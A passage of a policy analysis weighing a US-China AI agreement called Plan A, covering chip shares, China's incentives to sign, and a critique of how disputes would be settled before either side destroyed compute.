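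The choice also affects the balance between the United States and China. Freezing chips would keep China at about a tenth of the American total, so China would have much less reason to sign. Plan A gives China a larger share, which makes agreement easier but leaves the United States facing a stronger rival if the agreement fails. Forethought thinks China could end up dominant and counts this against the plan, but it considers the lower risk of an AI takeover more important.

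China might also see no need for a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to let its main rival inspect its data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. In Powell's terms, both could be willing to agree if each thought the other was rising, but it is hard to count on both being pessimistic at once.

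### Who decides what is forbidden

The same critique argues that Plan A is incomplete because it covers monitoring and destroying compute at length but includes almost nothing on how the two governments would settle a disagreement before one of them used the kill switch.

Its example comes from the plan's own scenario for 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns continuously on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want it banned because safety tests on a model would mean little if the model kept changing afterwards. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, the plan expects states to ban whatever a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

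One objection in the critique is that an international agreement is supposed to replace this sort of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure was meant to do. Leaders would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy without knowing what steps would come first in a disagreement. They would also worry that the rival might use the threat for other purposes. A state that depended less on AI than its rival might even want both sides' compute destroyed.

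One of the plan's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought public research and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic replied that nuclear deterrence relies on radar, which can show both sides that missiles are coming. With AI, the warning might come from a divided panel of experts, and a government that doubted the panel would see less reason to believe the threat.

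Public logs would help with part of this problem by giving both sides the same facts, but they wouldn't settle disputes in which both sides understood an experiment and disagreed about its risks. If bargaining strength decided each case, a state that won permission for a useful method would be stronger in the next dispute, which is the kind of bargain Fearon described.

Voting wouldn't easily solve this for two states, because any quota would either let the United States decide alone or give China an equal veto. Giving other countries votes would allow more arrangements, but the United States and China would each have to accept being outvoted on matters they considered vital. A lottery weighted by compute would give each side influence in exact proportion to its share, but neither government seems likely to let a lottery decide whether to allow superintelligence.
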